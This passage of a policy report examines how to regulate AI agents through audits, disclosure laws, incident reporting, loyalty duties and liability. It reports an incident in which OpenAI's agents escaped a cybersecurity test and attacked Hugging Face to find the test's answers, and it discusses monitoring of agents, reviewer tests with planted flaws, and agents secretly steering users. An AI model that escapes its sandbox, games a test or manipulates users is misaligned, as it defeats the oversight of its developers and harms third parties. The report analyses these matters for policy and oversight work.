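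That threat depends on governments having the money, experts and will to carry it out. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model can't supply political will, and that governments would still need their own technical experts. They think private fees would cover part of the cost. Even so, a government could be reluctant to revoke the licence of a regulator with 100 clients, because it would have to find them all a new regulator quickly.

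### Do audits work?

The most direct evidence on mandatory AI audits comes from hiring. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. Researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law may not have applied to many of the others, since it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Neither the researchers nor jobseekers could tell which employers were breaking the law.

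Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

Voluntary certificates also have limits. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, a few months before its biological weapons filters began failing to run on contractor chats. The certificate may not have covered those chats, and auditors of a management system check only samples of a company's work. But a customer who saw the certificate could easily have assumed that the company's announced safeguards were working. OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents after METR tested that monitoring, which suggests that auditors help more when they test a safeguard than when they check whether a company has a procedure for it.

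The risks of private regulation are clearer in older industries. Hadfield and Clark discuss the credit rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing do much of its own safety certification. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the regulator's supervision was inadequate. Hadfield and Clark treat both cases as evidence for stronger government checks on private regulators, not as reasons to abandon private regulation.

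In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. In an experiment with 473 factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for about half. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, remeasured some of the results and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

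The researchers changed several rules together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. But it reveals a problem for regulatory markets, where companies choose and pay their regulators so that competition will improve the service. A government could keep that choice but randomly assign separate auditors to check the results, and pay them from a levy on all the companies. For savings agents, those auditors could remeasure how many customers ended up in an unsuitable account, without relying on figures from the bank or the regulator it hired.

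## Transparency and incident reporting

Random audits would give a more accurate count of savers whose agents chose unsuitable accounts, but the count protects savers only if someone who can act on it receives it. Companies can disclose information about agents to four audiences, each of which would use it differently.

| What the company discloses | To whom | How it should help | Where it can fail |
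|---|---|---|---|
| That an agent is acting, for whom, and who pays its developer | Users and anyone the agent contacts | They check its advice or choose another agent | They don't notice, or can't tell how much a commission matters |
| The agent's limits | Deployers | They restrict the agent or add checks | The information is too general for their use |
| Safety tests | The public | Bad results cost the company customers | The company publishes only what looks good |
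| Incidents and usage data | Regulators | They warn other companies or order changes | The rules exclude the harm, or nobody has time to investigate |

### Telling people that an agent is acting

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents, which must disclose both that they are AIs and whom they act for. If the savings agent contacted a bank employee, it would have to identify itself as an AI acting for the saver. It should also remind its own user that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

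A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough on its own, and neither is calling the software an "assistant". The guidelines aren't binding, but they show companies how the Commission interprets the law.

Article 50 doesn't require an agent to disclose who pays its developer. An agent could truthfully tell the saver "I act for you" while its developer earned a commission from one of the banks. Consumer law may fill this gap, and the CMA already expects services to disclose such links. But a saver who learns that a bank paid £50 still doesn't know whether the payment changed the ranking, or which account would otherwise have come first.

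The duty also excludes exchanges between two agents when no person is meant to see the output. A seller's agent could therefore steer a shopper's agent without either having to identify itself under Article 50. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people that such a system is being used. This requirement will cover an agent that assesses loan applicants, but not one that picks savings accounts.

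### Telling deployers about an agent's limits

Deployers are in some ways a better audience for disclosures than users, because they have technical staff and legal duties. If a bank learned that a model favours headline interest rates, it could make its agent ask each customer when they will need the money.

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Developers of general-purpose models must already inform the companies that build on them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between these companies, and that disclosure duties don't solve the problem of divided responsibility.

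HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, can't foresee how each customer will use an agent, and the customer can't inspect the model. HubSpot has disclosed that an outside firm tested its product's security, but not the methods or results. That disclosure does little to help a customer decide what the agent should be allowed to do.

Deployers also need to share information with developers. If ten banks each see a few customers locked out of their savings, only the developer may be able to connect the cases.

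### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of public information about agents. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates because they could handle general tasks with limited supervision, were publicly available, and either attracted wide interest or came from a major developer. Twelve were chat products, five were browser agents and 13 were for businesses.

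For each agent, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information, such as how users could stop it and who had tested it. They relied on documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents' behaviour. A second researcher checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, giving 240 entries across all the agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 (56%) of these entries.

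| What the researchers could not find | Number of agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| Information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A safety framework | 10 |

Only four agents had their own system card (a report on a system's abilities and risks). Others had only reports on the underlying model, and these reports can't show what happens once the model can access a bank account or email. Nine agents came with results from tests of their abilities, often without comparable information on safety.

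Disclosure varied widely. The researchers found information on all eight safety items for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous in the index, and users had little chance to intervene once it started. The researchers found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing.

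A company with a blank entry may have run the test and kept the results private. The researchers also searched only in English and Mandarin. The index describes agents as of 31 December 2025, the day before California's disclosure law took effect and seven months before Article 50 did, so it can't show whether either law has helped.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The second edition covered fewer agents in more depth and used different criteria, so comparing their percentages would be misleading. Still, the two surveys, a year apart, found the same imbalance while disclosure was mostly voluntary. Companies have much more reason to publish test scores that attract customers than to publish failures.

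### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency and incident-reporting laws for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The theory behind these laws is that governments know too little to write good detailed rules, so they should first make companies produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

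The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing a new model, they must publish its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outsiders were involved. Usually every three months, they must also send the state a summary of risks from using their models internally.

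New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that it happened, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to add reporting duties, such as follow-up reports. The state's attorney general will enforce the law, and people harmed by a violation won't be able to sue under it, as IRMI notes.

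In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these incident reports and commits companies that sign it to sending the AI Office safety reports on their models. The code also covers "harmful manipulation", but its description of this risk focuses on AI that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

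| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
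| Effects on users' decisions | Notice that they are dealing with an AI; large-scale manipulation under the code | Not covered | Not covered |

California's definition of catastrophic risk shows how far removed these laws are from everyday decisions. To meet it, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property loss. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

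Suppose a faulty update led a savings agent to recommend bad accounts, costing a million people $500 each. The total loss would be $500 million, half of California's threshold. Even a loss three times as large would probably not count, because recommending a bad account isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct.

Narrow laws have an advantage because a small state office can't investigate every unwanted purchase. But legislators expected evidence from these laws to guide later policy, and the laws will produce almost none about how agents affect their users.

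### An incident that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, they exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

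At a hearing on 10 August, a state official testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Most of the law's reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

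The public learned about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly.

The disclosure still led California's attorney general to open an investigation, and Anthropic and Meta to publicise incidents of their own. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that cared less about its reputation could have kept quiet without breaking SB 53's reporting rule.

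State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits. The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Both positions are reasonable, but an agent attacking another company without instructions is not a routine incident.

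New York's shorter deadline would not solve this problem by itself, because it applies only to events that count as incidents. A better rule might require full reports on the worst cases and brief ones on near misses. Companies could report smaller failures as monthly totals, so that a regulator could notice an increase without reading thousands of reports.

### Disclosing how far decisions pass to agents

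AI companies also delegate their own decisions to agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research from a company's staff to its agents. The tasks transferred include doing the research, reviewing it, and eventually deciding what to study and which models to release.

At Anthropic, monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. People still make the most important decisions, but Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. That share was less than 1% in February.

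Companies choose which of these figures to publish and how to calculate them. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standard that would make companies disclose:

- the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both monitoring software and human reviewers
- the time between an agent's harmful action and a person fixing the problem
- how autonomously agents carry out each type of research task
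- how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking
- which decisions only people may make, and any that an agent made anyway
- how often people reject flawed proposals for those decisions

An OpenAI incident shows why the second measure needs to cover the whole response. Software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A large incident could also overwhelm reviewers. At 50 records a week, they would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags, although a company would presumably add staff in an emergency.

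**Testing reviewers with planted flaws.** Someone who formally approves a decision may just be accepting what an agent has prepared. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They therefore propose that companies plant flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. US airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to test samples for which only the examiner knows the correct results.

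Suppose a company plants 50 flawed proposals and its reviewers reject 40. The rejection rate, *p*, is 80%, but 50 proposals (*n*) are only a small sample. A common formula, the Wilson interval, shows how uncertain the rate is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the reviewers might miss anywhere from a ninth to a third of such flaws. If they rejected 35 of 50 the following year, nobody could be confident they had become worse. With 400 rejections out of 500, the interval would narrow to 76% to 83%.

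Companies should also publish how often reviewers reject good proposals, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted flaw and score 100%. An outsider should choose the flaws, since a company could improve its score by planting obvious ones. Even then, the score would probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because people behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge.

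Researchers at Apollo Research designed these measures to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI development, and their employer could gain work from the outside checks they recommend. But the reviewer test could also be useful for consumer agents. A bank could occasionally have its savings agent propose an account that locks the money away past the date the customer needs it, then cancel the transfer if the customer approves. The bank would need customers' consent to run such tests, and the tests would not reveal whether the agent had already filtered out a good account.

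### Does disclosure change what people and companies do?

Research on older kinds of notices gives little reason to expect users to read them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 people to join an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child. Almost all agreed, and 98% missed the clause. Yannis Bakos and colleagues (2014) found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers at online software shops opened the licence agreement.

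People can also see a notice and not change their behaviour, as in the experiment with a chatbot that promoted sponsored products. Disclosure can even make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the bias. An AI agent wouldn't necessarily react as those advisers did, but its developer might feel free to seek larger commissions after disclosing them.

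The Commission's guidelines note that people stop noticing repeated messages ("banner blindness") and recommend notices suited to the context. A savings app would probably do better to state its commission once, beside the account that pays it, than to put a general warning on every screen.

A simple grade that people can compare may work better than a notice. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved, and estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) found that a salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison, and found no clear evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Restaurants may have learned to do well in inspections without making their food much safer. The same could happen with AI safety scores.

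The best evidence that disclosure changes AI companies' behaviour comes from cases where experts read what was disclosed. OpenAI extended its monitoring after METR reported weaknesses in it, and Anthropic found an incident it had missed while preparing records to share with METR. METR could understand what it saw, and the companies had reason to care about its opinion. These are only two cases, and both companies had volunteered for the scrutiny.

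Savers are therefore more likely to benefit from disclosure if someone else reads the information for them. A comparison site could rank savings agents by results, and a regulator could question the worst performer.

### Secrecy, privacy and box-ticking

Companies object that disclosure can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. SB 53 allows them to remove such information from published documents, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what they removed and why. This compromise is reasonable if someone entitled to see the full version asks for it.

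The law also exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to admit mistakes, but it prevents researchers and competitors from learning from those mistakes. New York's office will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2028. When a fault affects many agents, a regulator could share the cause and the remedy much sooner without naming the company.

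Usage data raises privacy problems, but regulators can avoid most of them by collecting totals, such as the number of early withdrawals under each version of a model. Totals for small groups would need extra protection because they could still identify someone.

The objection that disclosure becomes a paperwork exercise is harder to answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026 the chair of the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

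Disclosure rules would work better if they required companies to report results instead of descriptions. An auditor can check a claim like "2% of customers withdrew their money early" but would find it almost impossible to disprove "We test our agent regularly." Laws can also punish false statements, as SB 53 does for statements about catastrophic risk. But companies will try to improve any number they have to publish, so regulators should sometimes change the tests or run their own.

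### Data that would reveal effects on decisions

None of these disclosures shows whether people choose differently because of an agent. A randomised comparison would provide the most informative data. Suppose a million people use a bank's savings agent. The agent also shows 10,000 of them, chosen at random, the three best accounts it rejected. If 1,500 of them (15%) pick one of the three, the agent's filtering probably determines the choice of about 150,000 of the million users.

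A different choice may not be a better one, since a high rate might tempt some people into overlooking the lock-in. The bank would therefore have to follow both groups for several months and compare how much interest they earned, how many withdrew early and how many regretted the choice.

Companies could report several other figures from records they already hold or could easily keep:

- how many people use the agent, and how many let it act without approval
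- how often users reject its proposals or reverse its actions within a month
- how often it picks an option that pays the company over an equally good one that doesn't
- how these results differ between groups of customers and between versions of the model

Effects on beliefs and values are harder to count. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from Claude's conversations, and other developers could apply the same method to their own products. If an independent body used the same model and definitions to analyze each company's conversations, the public could compare companies for the first time. Measuring changes in skill would require a direct test. For example, volunteers could compare five savings accounts on their own before they start using an agent and again a year later, as could a similar group who never had one.

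## New legal duties: loyalty, registration, approval and liability

Suppose figures like these showed that a savings agent often chose accounts that paid its developer a commission, even when better ones were available. A regulator could do more with that evidence if the law clearly required the developer to put savers first. The AI AGENT Act, a bill from US Senator Mark Warner, would create a duty of loyalty and a register of agents. Three other US bills would have officials or outside experts test the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. New liability rules would determine who pays when an agent causes a loss.

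| Tool | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Personal agents and the companies that provide them | A user authorises an agent to act on a large online platform | FTC | Bill in a US Senate committee |
| Registration | The same companies | An agent needs access to such a platform | FTC | Part of the same bill |
| Approval before release | Developers of the most powerful models | A developer plans to release a model or, under one bill, use it internally | US Commerce Department | Three proposals, none of them law |
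| Liability | Developers, deployers or users, depending on the rule | Someone suffers a loss | Courts | General rules in force; new EU product rules due on 9 December |

The current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills.

### What a duty of loyalty would forbid

A duty of loyalty requires someone to act in the interest of the person they serve, not for themselves or a third party. Lawyers already owe this duty to their clients, and trustees owe it to their beneficiaries. A summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) uses the same term for what AI agents would owe their users.

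The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), covers agents that a user has authorised to act on a platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. An agent may not act in a way that benefits itself to the user's detriment, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must also take the care an ordinarily prudent person would, and it may not use the user's data for advertising. Companies can't remove these duties through their terms of service, and users can't waive them.

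Suppose Bank A pays 4% interest and gives a savings app £50 for each new customer, while Bank B pays 4.5% and gives the app nothing. On £19,000, choosing Bank A costs the saver £95 a year. An app that chose Bank A for the commission would break its duty of loyalty even if it had disclosed the £50 and the saver had clicked "I agree", so the duty protects savers better than disclosure alone.

If both banks paid 4.5% on identical terms, the app could probably choose Bank A and keep the commission, because the saver would lose nothing. Trustees traditionally may not profit from their position without authorisation, which the people they serve can give. Warner's version is more lenient than this rule about harmless commissions but stricter about harmful ones.

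The June draft forbids benefits to the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software, but the commission goes to the company behind the software. A court would probably infer that Congress meant to include the company, and the ban on foreseeable harm might cover the commission anyway. Congress could avoid the dispute by explicitly including the company.

An agent that locks the money away by mistake isn't disloyal, since nobody gains from the error. The duty of care is more useful in that case, because a prudent person would ask when the saver needs the money. The draft would do less about harm to people's judgment. A chatbot that urges someone to leave a partner isn't managing an account on a platform, so it would fall outside the draft. An agent that encouraged dependence might cause "foreseeable harm", but the draft doesn't define harm.

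### How a regulator could prove disloyalty

The draft would hold a company responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents. Regulators can look for a pattern by repeating a request many times, and they could make that test more convincing by changing which bank pays the commission.

For example, the FTC could give an agent 400 requests in which two accounts are equally good and Bank A pays the commission, then repeat the requests with Bank B paying instead. Suppose the agent chose Bank A 260 times in the first round and 180 times in the second. The difference of 20 percentage points is almost six times its standard error (about 3.4 points), so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

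This test works only if the agent considers the commission when it chooses. If the developer had trained the model on past choices that favoured Bank A, moving the commission would not change the agent's choices. The FTC would then have to count how often the agent chose an account that was plainly worse for the user, and examine the developer's internal documents.

The draft requires agents to keep real-time records of "actions taken on the user's behalf" and show them to the user on request. It isn't clear whether rejecting an account counts as an action. If it doesn't, the records could leave out the most important evidence, though the FTC could close this gap in its regulations. Congress could also go beyond the draft and make any company that accepts commissions prove that its agent chose in the user's interest. The company holds the records, so it could produce the evidence far more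 easily than a saver.

### Registering agents

Under Warner's bill, companies that provide agents would register with the FTC and accept the duties of loyalty and care. In return, large platforms would have to let users' agents in on the same terms as the users themselves, and couldn't favour their own agents. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, sees the appeal of this and suggests in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that truly independent agents could help people find good deals and avoid manipulative website designs.

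Warner's office described the register as a list of "trusted AI agents" when he introduced the bill in July (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Registration alone wouldn't justify much trust, because the June draft would allow the FTC to let companies vouch for themselves at first. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate them, and a company could replace the model behind its agent in that time. A certified agent would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. The draft rules out certifiers that earn most of their revenue from one company, but a certifier could still depend on the industry as a whole.

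The FTC's power to remove a company from the register would matter more, since platforms could then refuse its agents. The FTC could also fine the company, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation, so misleading 10,000 savers could in theory cost a company over $500 million. Courts would probably impose much less, but the risk of a large fine could still outweigh the commissions.

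Some agents could avoid the register. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. An agent that dealt only with small banks would also fall outside the June draft. Yet someone who ran an agent only for personal use on a large platform would have to register, even though they would have no customers to mislead.

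China already has a registration system, but it covers algorithms and AI services, not individual agents. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise the public must file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply the same requirement to publicly available services that could have these effects, and also require a security assessment. The standard with 500 test questions, described earlier, helps companies prepare for this assessment. Chinese officials have tested models before allowing companies to launch them, so filing can work more like approval.

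The 2022 rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. That comes closer to protecting everyday decisions than the US proposals for approving models do. But filing an algorithm doesn't show whether a particular savings agent chose well.

### Approval before release

Each of the three US bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

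| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | The government can stop a dangerous model | A developer needs approval before each release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders |
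| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Revision of a bill that went to House committees in July | New Senate bill | Discussion draft |

A licence and a power to block differ most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose developers submit ten models and officials can assess only six in time. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the other four have to wait, which delays useful products. If the government only has a power to block, those four can go on sale with risks that nobody has checked.

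The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that a proposed requirement to test frontier AI models before release would bind developers only as far as the responsible agency can apply it. The institute adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors. That supports the SAFE AI Act's approach. But the federal centre that would do much of this work had no permanent leader in November, so it might struggle to recruit enough evaluators.

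The SAFE AI Act would also let that centre limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Sanders–Casar bill would go further and ban superintelligence.

Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of the tasks agents can handle keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would probably need time too, because someone has to set up the new regulator and choose the independent organisations.

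The Commerce Department has already used an existing export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Trahan calls the current federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", as Whitford (2026) reports in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*. A new law could at least give developers published criteria and a way to challenge a decision.

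None of this would do much for savers. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold selects models for their likely power, regardless of how an app uses them. Anthropic has proposed an even narrower trigger for blocking, which would let the government stop a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

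A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still favour options in the top row of a page. An app could also add a commission-driven ranking after the government had approved the model. To approve every such change, officials would have to review thousands of banking and shopping apps, many of which update every few weeks. For these products, an ongoing duty makes more sense than a single check before launch.

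### How liability changes a developer's incentives

Approval tries to prevent harm in advance. Liability makes someone pay afterwards, which gives companies a reason to prevent it. Under fault-based liability, the injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays for the losses it causes even if it was careful. (Product liability is usually a limited form of this, in which the injured person has to show that the product was defective.)

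The agent in the insurance example puts 2% of its 10,000 users in an unsuitable account, at a cost of £500 each. Suppose it causes this £100,000 loss every year. For £10,000 a year, the developer could make the agent ask each user when they need the money, which would halve the mistakes and prevent £50,000 of losses a year.

A court would probably consider the question a reasonable precaution, because it costs much less than the harm it prevents. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea in 1947 as *B* < *P* × *L*. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of a loss (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). The table shows what the developer would pay if every saver entitled to compensation received it.

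| Developer's choice | Cost under fault-based liability | Cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask | £100,000 in compensation | £100,000 in compensation |
| Asks | £10,000 for the question | £10,000 for the question and £50,000 in compensation |

Under either rule, the developer saves money by asking. The remaining £50,000 of losses falls on the unlucky savers under fault-based liability and on the developer under strict liability, though the developer could cover the cost by charging each user £5.

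In practice, many savers would never claim. Under fault-based liability, asking would pay for itself if more than 10% of those entitled to compensation received it. Under strict liability, the threshold would be 20%, because asking removes only half of the developer's compensation bill rather than all of it.

But savers would find it harder to win under fault-based liability, because they would have to prove carelessness. Suppose 5% won under fault-based liability and 40% under strict liability. Under fault-based liability, the developer would expect to pay £5,000 if the agent didn't ask the question, so it would save money by leaving the question out. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay £40,000 without the question and £30,000 with it, so it would include the question.

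Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court doesn't know about. Suppose the developer could spend another £5,000 on retraining the model, which would halve the remaining mistakes and prevent £25,000 of losses. If no court would expect the retraining, a developer that already asks the question gains nothing by doing it under fault-based liability. Under strict liability with full compensation, it saves a net £20,000. This matters for AI because developers know far more about their models than judges do.

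The EU is about to extend strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. Member states must apply its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive helps claimants by letting courts presume a defect in complex cases and order companies to disclose evidence. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, so a saver who lost £500 in interest would have to rely on other laws.

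The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That might help the saver's spouse if the agent emptied a shared account, but it might not help the saver, who chose to use the agent.

### When several parties contributed

Suppose the developer knew its model favoured headline interest rates and didn't tell the app company. The app never asked when the saver needed the money, and the saver ignored a clear warning about the two-year term. A court might assign 50% of the blame for a £500 loss to the developer, 30% to the app company and 20% to the saver. The saver would be entitled to £400, with the developer responsible for £250 and the app company for £150.

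If the app company went bankrupt, the amount the saver recovered would depend on how the law treats shared liability. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share, so the saver would get £250. Under joint and several liability, the saver could collect the full £400 from the developer, which would then have to try to recover £150 from the app company. English courts generally apply joint and several liability when two parties caused the same damage, while US states vary.

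Joint and several liability suits savers, who may not know which company made the mistake. It also gives developers a reason to be selective about who uses their models. They might refuse to supply small apps, or require them to carry insurance.

Reed and colleagues want regulation to consider what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the main responsibility on the regulated firm that uses the AI. They warn that responsibility for the actions of agents or the failure of machines usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. If nobody could, a fault-based rule may leave the saver with the whole loss. This favors strict liability, at least for companies that can spread the cost over many customers.

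The saver also has to deal with the bank that opened the account. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which has no force until a country adopts it. It makes the person using an automated system responsible for the system's transactions, unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under such a rule, the bank could usually hold the saver to the two-year term, and the saver would have to seek compensation from the companies behind the agent.

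Existing EU rules give little guidance on how to divide such losses among the consumer, the company behind the agent and the seller, according to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE. CERRE argues that until it is clear who bears the losses, people won't trust agents and companies will have little reason to offer them. Warner's bill doesn't settle the question either. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The June draft would set up a working group on agents' mistakes, but the group would cover only harm to businesses and the government.

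### Cost, small firms and vague duties

Davis Wright Tremaine expects a duty of loyalty to strain companies that rely on advertising and user profiles, and push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. The cost to users could be modest. If one saver in five opens an account each year that earns the app a £50 commission, the app makes £10 a year per user, which it could replace by charging 83p a month. A saver with £19,000 who gains three percentage points of interest is £570 a year better off. But people with little money gain less, and many might prefer a free agent without noticing what its bias costs them. A public service like the one Mills proposes would help them more than a subscription.

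Lawmakers can exempt small firms from approval fairly easily, because few of them train frontier models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets heavier duties for developers that spend more on AI. An earlier draft applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But a small firm can cheat its customers as easily as a large one, so it would be reasonable to keep the duty of loyalty for everyone with customers, while simplifying registration for small companies and exempting people who run an agent only for themselves.

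Strict liability works less well when the firm is small. A faulty update could put all 10,000 of an app's savers in an unsuitable account and cost them £5 million in total. Compensating them would bankrupt many app firms, and the savers would recover little. Compulsory insurance would protect savers if insurers were willing to sell it, but some already exclude generative AI from their policies.

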